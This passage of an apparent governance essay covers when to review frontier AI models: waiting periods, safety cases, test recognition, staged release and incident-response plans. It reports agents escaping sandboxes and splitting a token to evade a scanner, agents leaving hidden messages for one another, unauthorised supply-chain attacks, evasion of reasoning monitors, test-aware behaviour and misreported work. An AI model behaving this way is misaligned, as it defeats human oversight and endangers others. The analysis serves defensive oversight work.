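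People still run the research. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But in informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

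The estimate of doubled progress has problems too. It relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

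Even with these doubts, the investigation shows why a reviewer needs internal records. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. METR's figure on Anthropic's own index was 1.9, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models.

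Insiders and experts had also underestimated the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as setting a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" that the company has already crossed. The policy covers how Anthropic makes development and deployment decisions, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against it.

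### Waiting periods

If each model helps build a better one sooner, the time available for review shrinks with every generation. Amodei's answer is to delay using new models to help build their successors, by 14 days at Anthropic and by 60 to 90 days under the law he proposes. Infocom reports that Anthropic's delay starts when it finishes training a frontier model. The delay applies to capabilities work but not safety work.

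He argues that AI models can't yet build their successors without people but could soon be able to. Even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The cost depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, about four months, and does research s times as fast with the newest model as with the previous one. During a wait of w days, the developer has to use the older model. The next model then arrives late by

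delay = w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Wait | Share of the 120 days without the newest model | Delay if research is 25% faster with it | Delay if research is twice as fast | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 12 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 75% | 18 days | 45 days | 4 |

The 25% figure is invented. Anthropic's polls would imply a doubling, since staff reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but METR's doubts about the polls make that a high estimate. The formula also assumes that a better model speeds up everything, but a training run still needs weeks of computing.

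The last column assumes that each model must wait before it can help build the next, and that everything else takes no time. Today's pace of three generations a year is below the limit that any of the three waits would set. If AI became able to build a successor in a few days, a 90-day wait would hold the developer to four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. A 14-day wait would therefore be a small burden now, but it would also do little to slow development in the situation Amodei fears most.

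The interval between new models may already be shorter than four months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If each model had to wait 60 days, one could still be waiting when its successor was finished.

### What could be learned in the time

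Some problems appear quickly, such as the hole the long-running model found in its sandbox within an hour. For rarer behaviour, the number of sessions matters more than the number of days. Suppose a model does something serious once in every 10,000 sessions, and staff on exempt safety work run 500 sessions a day. If the monitors detect every occurrence, staff have about a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 14 days, 95% in 60 days and 99% in 90. Running 2,000 sessions a day would raise the 14-day figure to 94%.

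Observing more sessions doesn't help with problems that take a long time to appear. Some sessions last for weeks, so one might not finish within a 14-day wait. Sabotage of a successor may not be visible until that successor exists. Investigations also take time. METR and Redwood needed three weeks to find flaws in OpenAI's monitoring last summer. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, during which METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down. Thezvi reports that Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI.

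A two-week wait is long enough for a set of planned tests and a brief outside review. A full investigation would need closer to 90 days. Neither wait is much use if the developer does nothing during it. A law should therefore name the tests due by the end of the wait, and extend the wait if those tests find a serious problem.

### Competition and enforcement

A developer that waits alone falls behind its rivals. If the newest model makes research 25% faster, a 90-day wait would set the developer back about seven weeks a year, compared with about eight days for a 14-day wait. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so seven weeks is a long delay, which may explain why Anthropic chose the shorter wait for itself. A national law would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Infocom reports that Donald Trump has cited the risk of China catching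 up to argue for milder rules. Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips to preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful.

Enforcement looks harder to me than competition, because everything happens inside the company.

 

The exemption for safety work is the clearest weakness, because a team that uses the new model to improve training environments or debug research code may be helping both safety and capabilities. The developer could reduce the ambiguity by listing exempt projects in advance and giving the model separate accounts for them.

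The rule must also define clearly when the wait starts. If it starts when training ends, a developer could use a nearly finished checkpoint while training continues. Amodei's proposal covers a much more capable model, so a developer could also make several small upgrades without waiting for any of them. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. To catch indirect use, an inspector would have to check whether the new model had generated training data for its successor or graded the successor's work.

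### When internal use began before the review

Testing and internal deployment overlap, so an early start to deployment is easy to hide or miss. OpenAI's research stage, for example, includes training models, testing them, and using them in sandboxes. The company describes the NanoGPT case as an internal evaluation, but it reports the case among the lessons of internal use, and other people adopted the research the model produced.

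A practical test is what happens to the output. In an evaluation, staff score the model's work and usually discard it. Once they merge its code, rely on its analysis or train another model on its data, they have deployed it, whatever they call the project. A reviewer can look for the date in several kinds of record:

- the first account or password that gave the model access to a live company system
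- the first code change written by the model that staff accepted
- spending on the model by team, since everyday work tends to produce steady use and tests produce bursts
- surveys that ask staff how much the model speeds up their work

The reviewer then compares the earliest date with the approval date. METR's access at Anthropic shows that this is feasible. thezvi lists agent spending over time, code changes and staff surveys among the records METR received. But METR knew the unreleased models by codenames that differed from the ones used inside the company, so a reviewer would need a list matching the two to make much use of the logs. OpenAI's assessors would find the check harder. The public radio station WXPR reports that they can't read the company's internal Slack, where staff might mention a model months before its official deployment.

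Partial access can also make it unclear when internal deployment begins. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has pushed back the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, which leaves open whether some employees were already using it. The first review should come before any employee uses a model for real work, even if only ten people have access.

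## Review before release and after it

Reviewers have the most evidence just before release, but they also face the most pressure to approve. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

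### The review, step by step

The developer first has to settle on the exact version it wants to release, including the weights and the instructions, tools, filters and monitors around them, because a test of one combination is weak evidence about another. Developers sometimes make late changes. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. After such a change, a reviewer needs to know which tests the developer repeated.

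The developer then completes the tests. Testers should measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off to learn what the model can do, and test misuse with the safeguards on to learn what a customer could get from it. The developer should write down the pass marks before it sees any results.

Next, the developer gives outside reviewers the safety case, the underlying transcripts, including those of failed tests, and time to read them. One round of an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, described below, took about four person-months. Six people working full time might do that in three weeks if they could divide the work neatly. The developer then answers each objection in writing. It can change the model, narrow the claim, add evidence, or admit that a risk remains and explain why it is acceptable. With time for the answers and a second reading, the whole review would probably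 take five or six weeks. Reviewers could save some time by spending the first few days checking only that the case is complete, and sending it back if it isn't.

The decision can be to release the model, release it with restrictions, or withhold it. The written record should give the reasons, any dissent, and the conditions under which the approval lapses. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a public record of this kind, with sections on training, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards, as well as a change log. OpenAI published the card on the day it released the model, as the law allows, so the public could comment only after OpenAI had made its decision.

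### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their team of six had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, and each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end.

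The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence and looks for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step. Members first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other. Later they worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed DeepMind's evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

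DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth to match the most skilled humans. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first part assumes that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion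 threshold for severe economic harm. The CrowdStrike outage passes that threshold on British losses alone.

The second part relies on tests. The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The awareness tests scored what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model that didn't understand its situation from one that understood and chose not to act. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

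The case also lacked more basic information. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision or meant it as research. It didn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case set no target for acceptable risk and gave no evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

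These criticisms are fair if the paper is judged as support for a deployment decision, as the reviewers judged it, but DeepMind may never have intended it to meet that standard. The company may also have some of the missing documents. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument, which also gave them more to criticize.

The review also came too late to affect any decision. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared eleven months after the case. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, their three-month review would have left only one month to use the result. To review a case before a real release, reviewers would have to work full time and start while the case was still a draft.

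Barrett and colleagues ask developers to provide:

- the decision that the case supports, the exact version of the model, and who will use it and where
- the claims, arguments and evidence in a structured form, with the weakest parts marked
- the full design of each test, including prompts, tools, pass marks, and any steps taken to detect deliberate underperformance
- a log of hazards, a target for acceptable risk, and an estimate of the risk that remains
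- sample logs, monitor outputs and near misses, and preferably a chance to run the tests independently
- how long the case should hold, and what would end it sooner

They also want the named author to be the company instead of individual employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. Most of this material would be easy to supply if the developer had kept it since the start of training, but hard to reconstruct in the weeks before a launch.

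### When models recognise tests

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. According to Sharma in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that a model may behave safely in a controlled test and differently once people are using it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so one of the main ways to notice the problem is becoming less reliable.

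Suppose a model would seriously misbehave in 1% of real sessions, and testers run 300 sessions. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the testers have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 26%, and the testers would need about 3,000 sessions to get back to 95%. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more sessions would not reveal the misbehaviour.

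A new version of a model can also appear safer only because it is better at recognising tests. Suppose two versions behave well whenever they recognise a test and misbehave 1% of the time otherwise. If the first recognises half its tests and the second recognises nine in ten, the rate of bad behaviour that testers see falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, although the second version behaves no better with customers.

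Reviewers can build tests from real sessions and rely more on records of staff use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. They can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. None of these methods fully solves the problem. As models recognize tests more often, a safety case should depend more on limiting the model's access and monitoring its actions, which can work whatever the model believes about its situation.

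Better tests would still be limited in what they could show. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that nobody knows how to show this by testing behaviour alone.

### Two decisions about Astra

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that at the start of September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity and released it with restrictions. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

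Those restrictions are a sensible defence against misuse, but they may do less to stop a model that attacks unprompted. AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. AISI ran its simulations with OpenAI's hacking filters off, so the product on sale may behave better. It reported the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may have known earlier, but until then its customers lacked that information when deciding whether to use the model.

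On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 had improved on laziness but become worse at staying within scope, and a reviewer who looked only at an average score could have missed the decline.

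OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. So although the decision protected customers, reviews of training and internal use still have to cover the model.

Altman called the decision normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, it is limited evidence of how OpenAI would behave when safety and sales conflict, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A model that customers loved but that endangered other people would be a harder test.

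OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. The company said the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had failed. A reviewer should ask for all three models' scores on the same tests and for the pass mark. Without a fixed pass mark, each version could be slightly worse than the last and still look acceptable.

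Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute also wants government-approved regulators to check developers' safety. An outside regulator might not have improved this decision, since OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. It would matter more if managers overruled researchers who raised similar concerns. The reviewer should therefore receive staff objections directly, including those that the final safety case leaves out.

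### Release in steps

A developer can also release a model gradually. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. It launched the model widely after further government testing (Nair, 2026, *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*). Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version to the public several months later.

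In a staged release, as in drug trials, each group of users provides evidence for the next decision. But vetted partners are unlikely to attempt crimes, so a first stage without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Paid attackers should therefore try to break the safeguards during that stage. Each stage also needs a condition for moving to the next, or it only delays the launch. One such condition is a minimum number of monitored sessions with no serious alert left unexplained.

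A US executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough for a well-staffed team to review the model once, but probably too short for a second review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers such reviews reasonable in principle, but objects that the government has published no criteria or timetable and plans to keep the framework secret. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

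The scheme was also less voluntary in practice than it was officially. That same summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The United States therefore had something close to a release gate for a while, but developers couldn't know in advance what it required.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can't take the model back, so the full review has to come before release, and reviewers should assume that the safeguards are gone. Testers need to examine the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. OpenAI did something like this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology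 and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level.

The safety case must also cover a longer period, because other people will keep improving the model for years. The one-year buffer in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues would be too short. A developer could run the model on its own servers for six months and publish the weights only if nothing in that time undermined the case. Independent researchers would lose six months of work with the weights, but the developer would find many of the model's faults while it could still withdraw the model.

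### What should reopen a safety case

A safety case can go out of date while the model stays the same. Barrett and colleagues want each one to state when it stops being valid, so that it doesn't "degrade silently" as the system and its surroundings change. Five events seem important enough to reopen it:

| Event | Example | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or wider access | A chatbot gains control of a computer | Abilities with the new tools, and what the model can reach |
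| Retraining | A routine update to a model on sale | Behaviour and safeguards, including tests the old version passed |
| New way of misuse | A jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests | Every claim that relies on the broken safeguard, for every model that uses it |
| Incident | An agent breaks into an outside system | The claim that the incident contradicts, with a replay of the failure |
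| Set date | Three months since the last review | Assumptions about users, attackers and outside software |

The developer chooses when to retrain a model or give it new tools, so the review can come before the change. When a new jailbreak or an incident prompts the review, people are already using the model, so the safety case should name who can restrict the model during the review and which functions they would switch off first.

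Reviewing on a set date catches gradual changes, such as customers building better software around the model. Three months is a judgement call, but it is close to other proposals. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders, with detailed reports at least quarterly, and DeepMind chose four months for its scheming safety case.

Developers should review a safety case on scheduled dates and reopen it early if a model's abilities clearly jump. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models the company develops before the next scheduled test will too. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are meanwhile working to improve planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful but also weaken the argument that it can't scheme. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, new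 complexity also emerges at each level of capability. After a large jump, it would therefore be safer to write a new case than to amend the old one.

### What companies promise

OpenAI already reviews some changes made after release, including retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new results for an October update of two existing models, including results on jailbreaks, deception and obedience to restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialised life sciences model that has its own biological tests and is available only to trusted users.

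OpenAI's written promises are looser. Its May 2026 governance framework says the company will update the document as its processes and regulatory requirements change, which leaves the timing largely to OpenAI. Frameworks can also become outdated as models advance. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI in August 2026 described its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

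The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use.

Several of the weaknesses concern timing. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who can veto a decision, so outsiders can't predict when work would stop. Most also score near zero on commitments to search for unknown risks, so a company might learn of a new way to misuse a model only after someone had used it.

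The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The study scores companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, so some low scores may reflect a different approach to managing risk. Three of the framework's writers also worked on the study, and one of them, Henry Papadatos, helped conceive the DeepMind review, so these criticisms are not fully independent of each other.

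The study also found that some companies weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change. A dated change log with a reason for each revision would be an easy way to fix this.

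## When to review and test incident-response plans

A safety case is an argument that a serious incident is unlikely, and an incident-response plan covers what people will do if one happens anyway. Reviewers can start on the plan earlier than on the safety case because much of the plan concerns staff, switches and phone numbers that exist before the model does. For example, they don't need to know how good the model will be at hacking to ask who may stop a run at three in the morning.

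Developers also have to finish reviewing and testing an incident-response plan earlier than a safety case. They can add to a safety case as test results come in, but the plan must work as soon as something can go wrong. The weights can be stolen as soon as pretraining produces its first checkpoint, and an agent can attack once the model first gets tools, in RL or in an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was not ready in time. The evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach began without any monitor for misaligned behaviour running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

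### What an early plan will miss

A plan written before anyone knows the model's abilities may not address the incident that occurs. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that none of the company's tests had covered. It split an authentication token in two to get past a scanner, which few planners would have predicted.

This objection holds for part of the plan. Monitors need some idea of what to look for, and a stop that takes an hour may be quick enough for one model but too slow for the next. But several failures in 2026 had little to do with unforeseen abilities. In June, OpenAI's responders let a run continue even though they knew that agents had taken over a server. In the Medicare case, staff didn't know whom to call. A named person with a duty to stop the run and a list of government contacts would have been useful whatever the agents had done.

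The developer could split the plan in two. A general part would cover authority, stopping, records and contacts, and a reviewer would approve it before the first run. A short annex for each model would list the most likely incidents and how fast each could do damage, and the reviewer would check it again at every stage.

The annex can reuse work done for the safety case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering that traces how the people and machines controlling a system could fail to keep it safe. It suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with government bodies, which could use them in response plans and exercises. It also suggests involving the companies that supply computing power and network connections, which might be able to cut off an agent that had escaped the developer's own controls.

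### What to check, and how

A reviewer should first compare everything running on the cluster on a given day with the list of monitored jobs, to find out which jobs nobody is watching. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every RL run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most of this work, so a reviewer should ask about the rest.

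The lightweight classifiers that screen a model's internal activity may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next stage, an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent work. If an agent spread its misbehaviour over 14 pieces of traffic, that sample would have about an even chance of including at least one. With 45 pieces, the chance would be 90%. The AI reviewer would still have to recognise the misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the AI reviewer.

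Outsiders detect incidents too, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI's governance framework lists users, regulators and the press among its sources of reports. To test how the company handles such reports, a reviewer could send a realistic warning to its public contact address on a Saturday night and time the reply.

Reviewers should next check who may stop a run. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for incident planning, recommends a response team drawn from IT, cybersecurity, AI development, legal, communications and the relevant business units, plus outside experts. Such a team can manage an investigation, but it can't assemble in half an hour at night. One person on each shift should therefore be able to stop a run alone, and shouldn't be penalized for a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes the safety, security and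 research teams jointly responsible for stopping a run, but doesn't say whose view prevails if they disagree.

To test the records, the reviewer can pick an hour from an old run and ask for everything the agents did in it, including network logs. They should also check that stopping a job doesn't delete its sandbox, because investigators may need the files inside. They can check the contact list by calling some of the numbers.

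### How long a stop takes

OpenAI has published enough figures to calculate the longest delay it plans for:

| Step | Planned limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system raises an alert after a concern surfaces | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Staff rule out a false alarm or pause the work | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Control Room cuts off model output after the order | 35 seconds | 60 minutes 35 seconds |

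The first limit is a target rather than a guarantee. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms the two half-hour steps. The last step takes only about 1% of the total delay, so making it instantaneous, as OpenAI hopes to do, would hardly shorten it.

The total leaves out any time before a concern surfaces. NDTV Profit reports that in frontier RL runs the AI reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn, which can be long, and whenever the agent summarises its work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The longest planned delay, measured from the harmful act, would then be 90 minutes and 35 seconds.

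Even that assumes a monitor flags the activity, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after a stop, although it gets no more output from the model. A program the agent had planted on someone else's server could presumably keep running too.

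People can respond more slowly than planned, as they did in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the DNS fault. According to Diario TI, the monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the model got out. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff had to shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later. The run hadn't stopped automatically as they expected, and OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

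Control Room, introduced in November, should fix the mechanical part of that failure. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that monitors can now order a stop themselves. But the 35 seconds it takes to stop a model begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to intervene, so a reviewer should concentrate on that decision.

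Whether an hour is short enough depends on how quickly the damage happens. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from their sandbox and the breach of Hugging Face, which leaves plenty of time. But Knight Capital's faulty trading software did its damage in 45 minutes. The number of agents also matters. If 1,200 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 432,000 actions in the hour before the planned stop.

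### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's estimate of 20% extra computing for monitoring applies only to monitored work, and it varies a lot by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't said what share of its total computing is monitored. If the share were half, monitoring would add 10% to the total, and the unmonitored half would have no planned stopping time. A reviewer needs that share to interpret the other figures, and should ask for it again after a budget cut.

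False alarms are another problem, because staff who have dismissed many of them will probably look less carefully at the next one. The reviewer should therefore see how long staff spent on recent alerts and how many of those alerts were false. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it uses Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### Conditions for restarting

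OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after fixing the package server, and agents regained internet access a day later. The developer should write down the conditions for restarting before any incident, because everyone will be under pressure to accept the first plausible fix while the cluster sits idle.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that responders must remove the threat an AI system poses before they relax its containment. Otherwise, the restart recreates the conditions that led to the incident. He is writing about catastrophes, in which a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. An ordinary incident is more likely to leave behind stolen passwords, planted programs or messages to other agents. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on the package server since May, and a new agent that found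 old messages might be able to continue where the last one stopped.

Before a serious incident counts as closed, a reviewer should see evidence that:

- staff know how the agent got out, and have closed that route everywhere it exists
- they have replaced every password and key the agent could have read
- they have found the other checkpoints and jobs that might behave the same way
- the new safeguards catch the recorded behaviour, including cases the engineers didn't use to design them
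- someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule has agreed to the restart

The Insider reports that after the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. That is a good condition for resuming because an outsider can test it, whereas a promise to resume when the company feels confident in its safeguards would be much harder to check.

Restarts after false alarms need a quicker approval process, because staff would hesitate to order a stop if every one led to a week of paperwork. A single manager could approve the restart within the hour once the team had shown that nothing left the sandbox, and a reviewer could later examine a sample of those decisions.

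### Testing the stop

A reviewer can learn what the company intends by reading the plan. A reader of OpenAI's August procedure would have expected the September run to stop in time. Exercises are a better test of whether the plan will work, and some parts of it are easy enough to test repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system built to keep working when others fail. Raj explains that each research job gets an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing output. The check is in that software because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs, which makes the job code a poor place for a safety mechanism. The Insider reports that all output is blocked when Control Room itself goes down, and that this block already covered frontier research in November and would cover other research within days. CIOL found no independent results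 showing how the system performs under different conditions.

A reviewer could get such results by starting hundreds of small, harmless jobs and ordering them to stop at random times. About 300 successful stops in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred stop orders fails. The reviewer should also take Control Room offline in a planned test to see whether output stops, and try to run a job without an identification number.

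### An exercise for a training run

How people behave when the evidence is unclear is harder to test. In the exercise below, a script simulates a misbehaving agent, so no real model has to attack anything. Only two people at the company know about the exercise in advance.

1. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the script starts sending data from a job on the training cluster to a server that the reviewer controls. It does so slowly, through a service the job normally uses.
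2. The reviewer records when the monitors notice. If they haven't after a set time, that part of the exercise has failed, and the reviewer raises the alert by hand to test the rest.
3. The first person on call has secretly agreed not to answer, so the alert has to reach someone else.
4. The evidence is ambiguous. A log suggests that the traffic could be routine, but nobody can prove it within half an hour. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should now pause the job.
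5. The automatic stop fails, as it did in September, and staff must find another way.
6. The reviewer asks for a full record of what the script did and compares it with their own copy.
7. Staff contact the owner of the outside server, played by one of the reviewer's colleagues, who asks awkward questions.
8. In the morning, a senior researcher presents a partial fix and asks to restart.

The reviewer should decide what counts as passing before the test begins. For example, responders might have to stop the system within an hour of the alert, keep a complete record, and refuse a request to restart it.

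A small job is enough for most of these exercises, but it doesn't test whether staff would dare to stop an expensive one. Once in each major run, an exercise should stop the run itself. A two-hour stop delays a 100-day run by less than 0.1% if the run can resume properly from a checkpoint, which the exercise also tests.

### An exercise for a released model

Releasing a model changes the problem because customers depend on it. Raj notes that OpenAI uses separate systems to take down released models, so a good result from Control Room doesn't show whether those systems work.

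Suppose an outside researcher reports on a Friday evening that a new jailbreak makes the model help with break-ins, and posts part of the method online. Some customers are already using the jailbreak, while another customer, a hospital, relies on the model to schedule operations. The team must decide whether to block a class of requests, remove tools, suspend accounts, go back to an older version or withdraw the model. Each option stops more misuse than the one before it but probably harms more honest customers.

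The reviewer times how long the choice takes to make, and then how long it takes to reach every server, including those of any cloud company that resells the model. A few customers should take part by switching to their backup. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. That seems true on this smaller scale too, since a manager who has watched the hospital run on an older model for an afternoon will find it easier to withdraw the new one.

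A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, so the exercise should test how quickly the developer can warn likely victims and help them defend themselves.

### What OpenAI has published about its plan

OpenAI's governance framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff assess whether an event counts as an incident and how severe it is, then notify the right internal teams. Response teams contain the problem and look for its cause, scope and effects. OpenAI then makes longer-term fixes and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

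That outline is reasonable, but the framework's account of the plan leaves out exercises, time limits for a stop, and who may order one. The August post supplied some of these details for research. Making a retrospective optional is a weakness, because a team that misunderstood an incident may also misjudge whether it needs a closer look. OpenAI's leaders didn't see the significance of the agents' messages before July.

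An agent breaking into a server could fall under both this plan and OpenAI's separate cybersecurity plan, so an exercise should include such a case to see which team takes charge.

### Research on AI emergency preparedness

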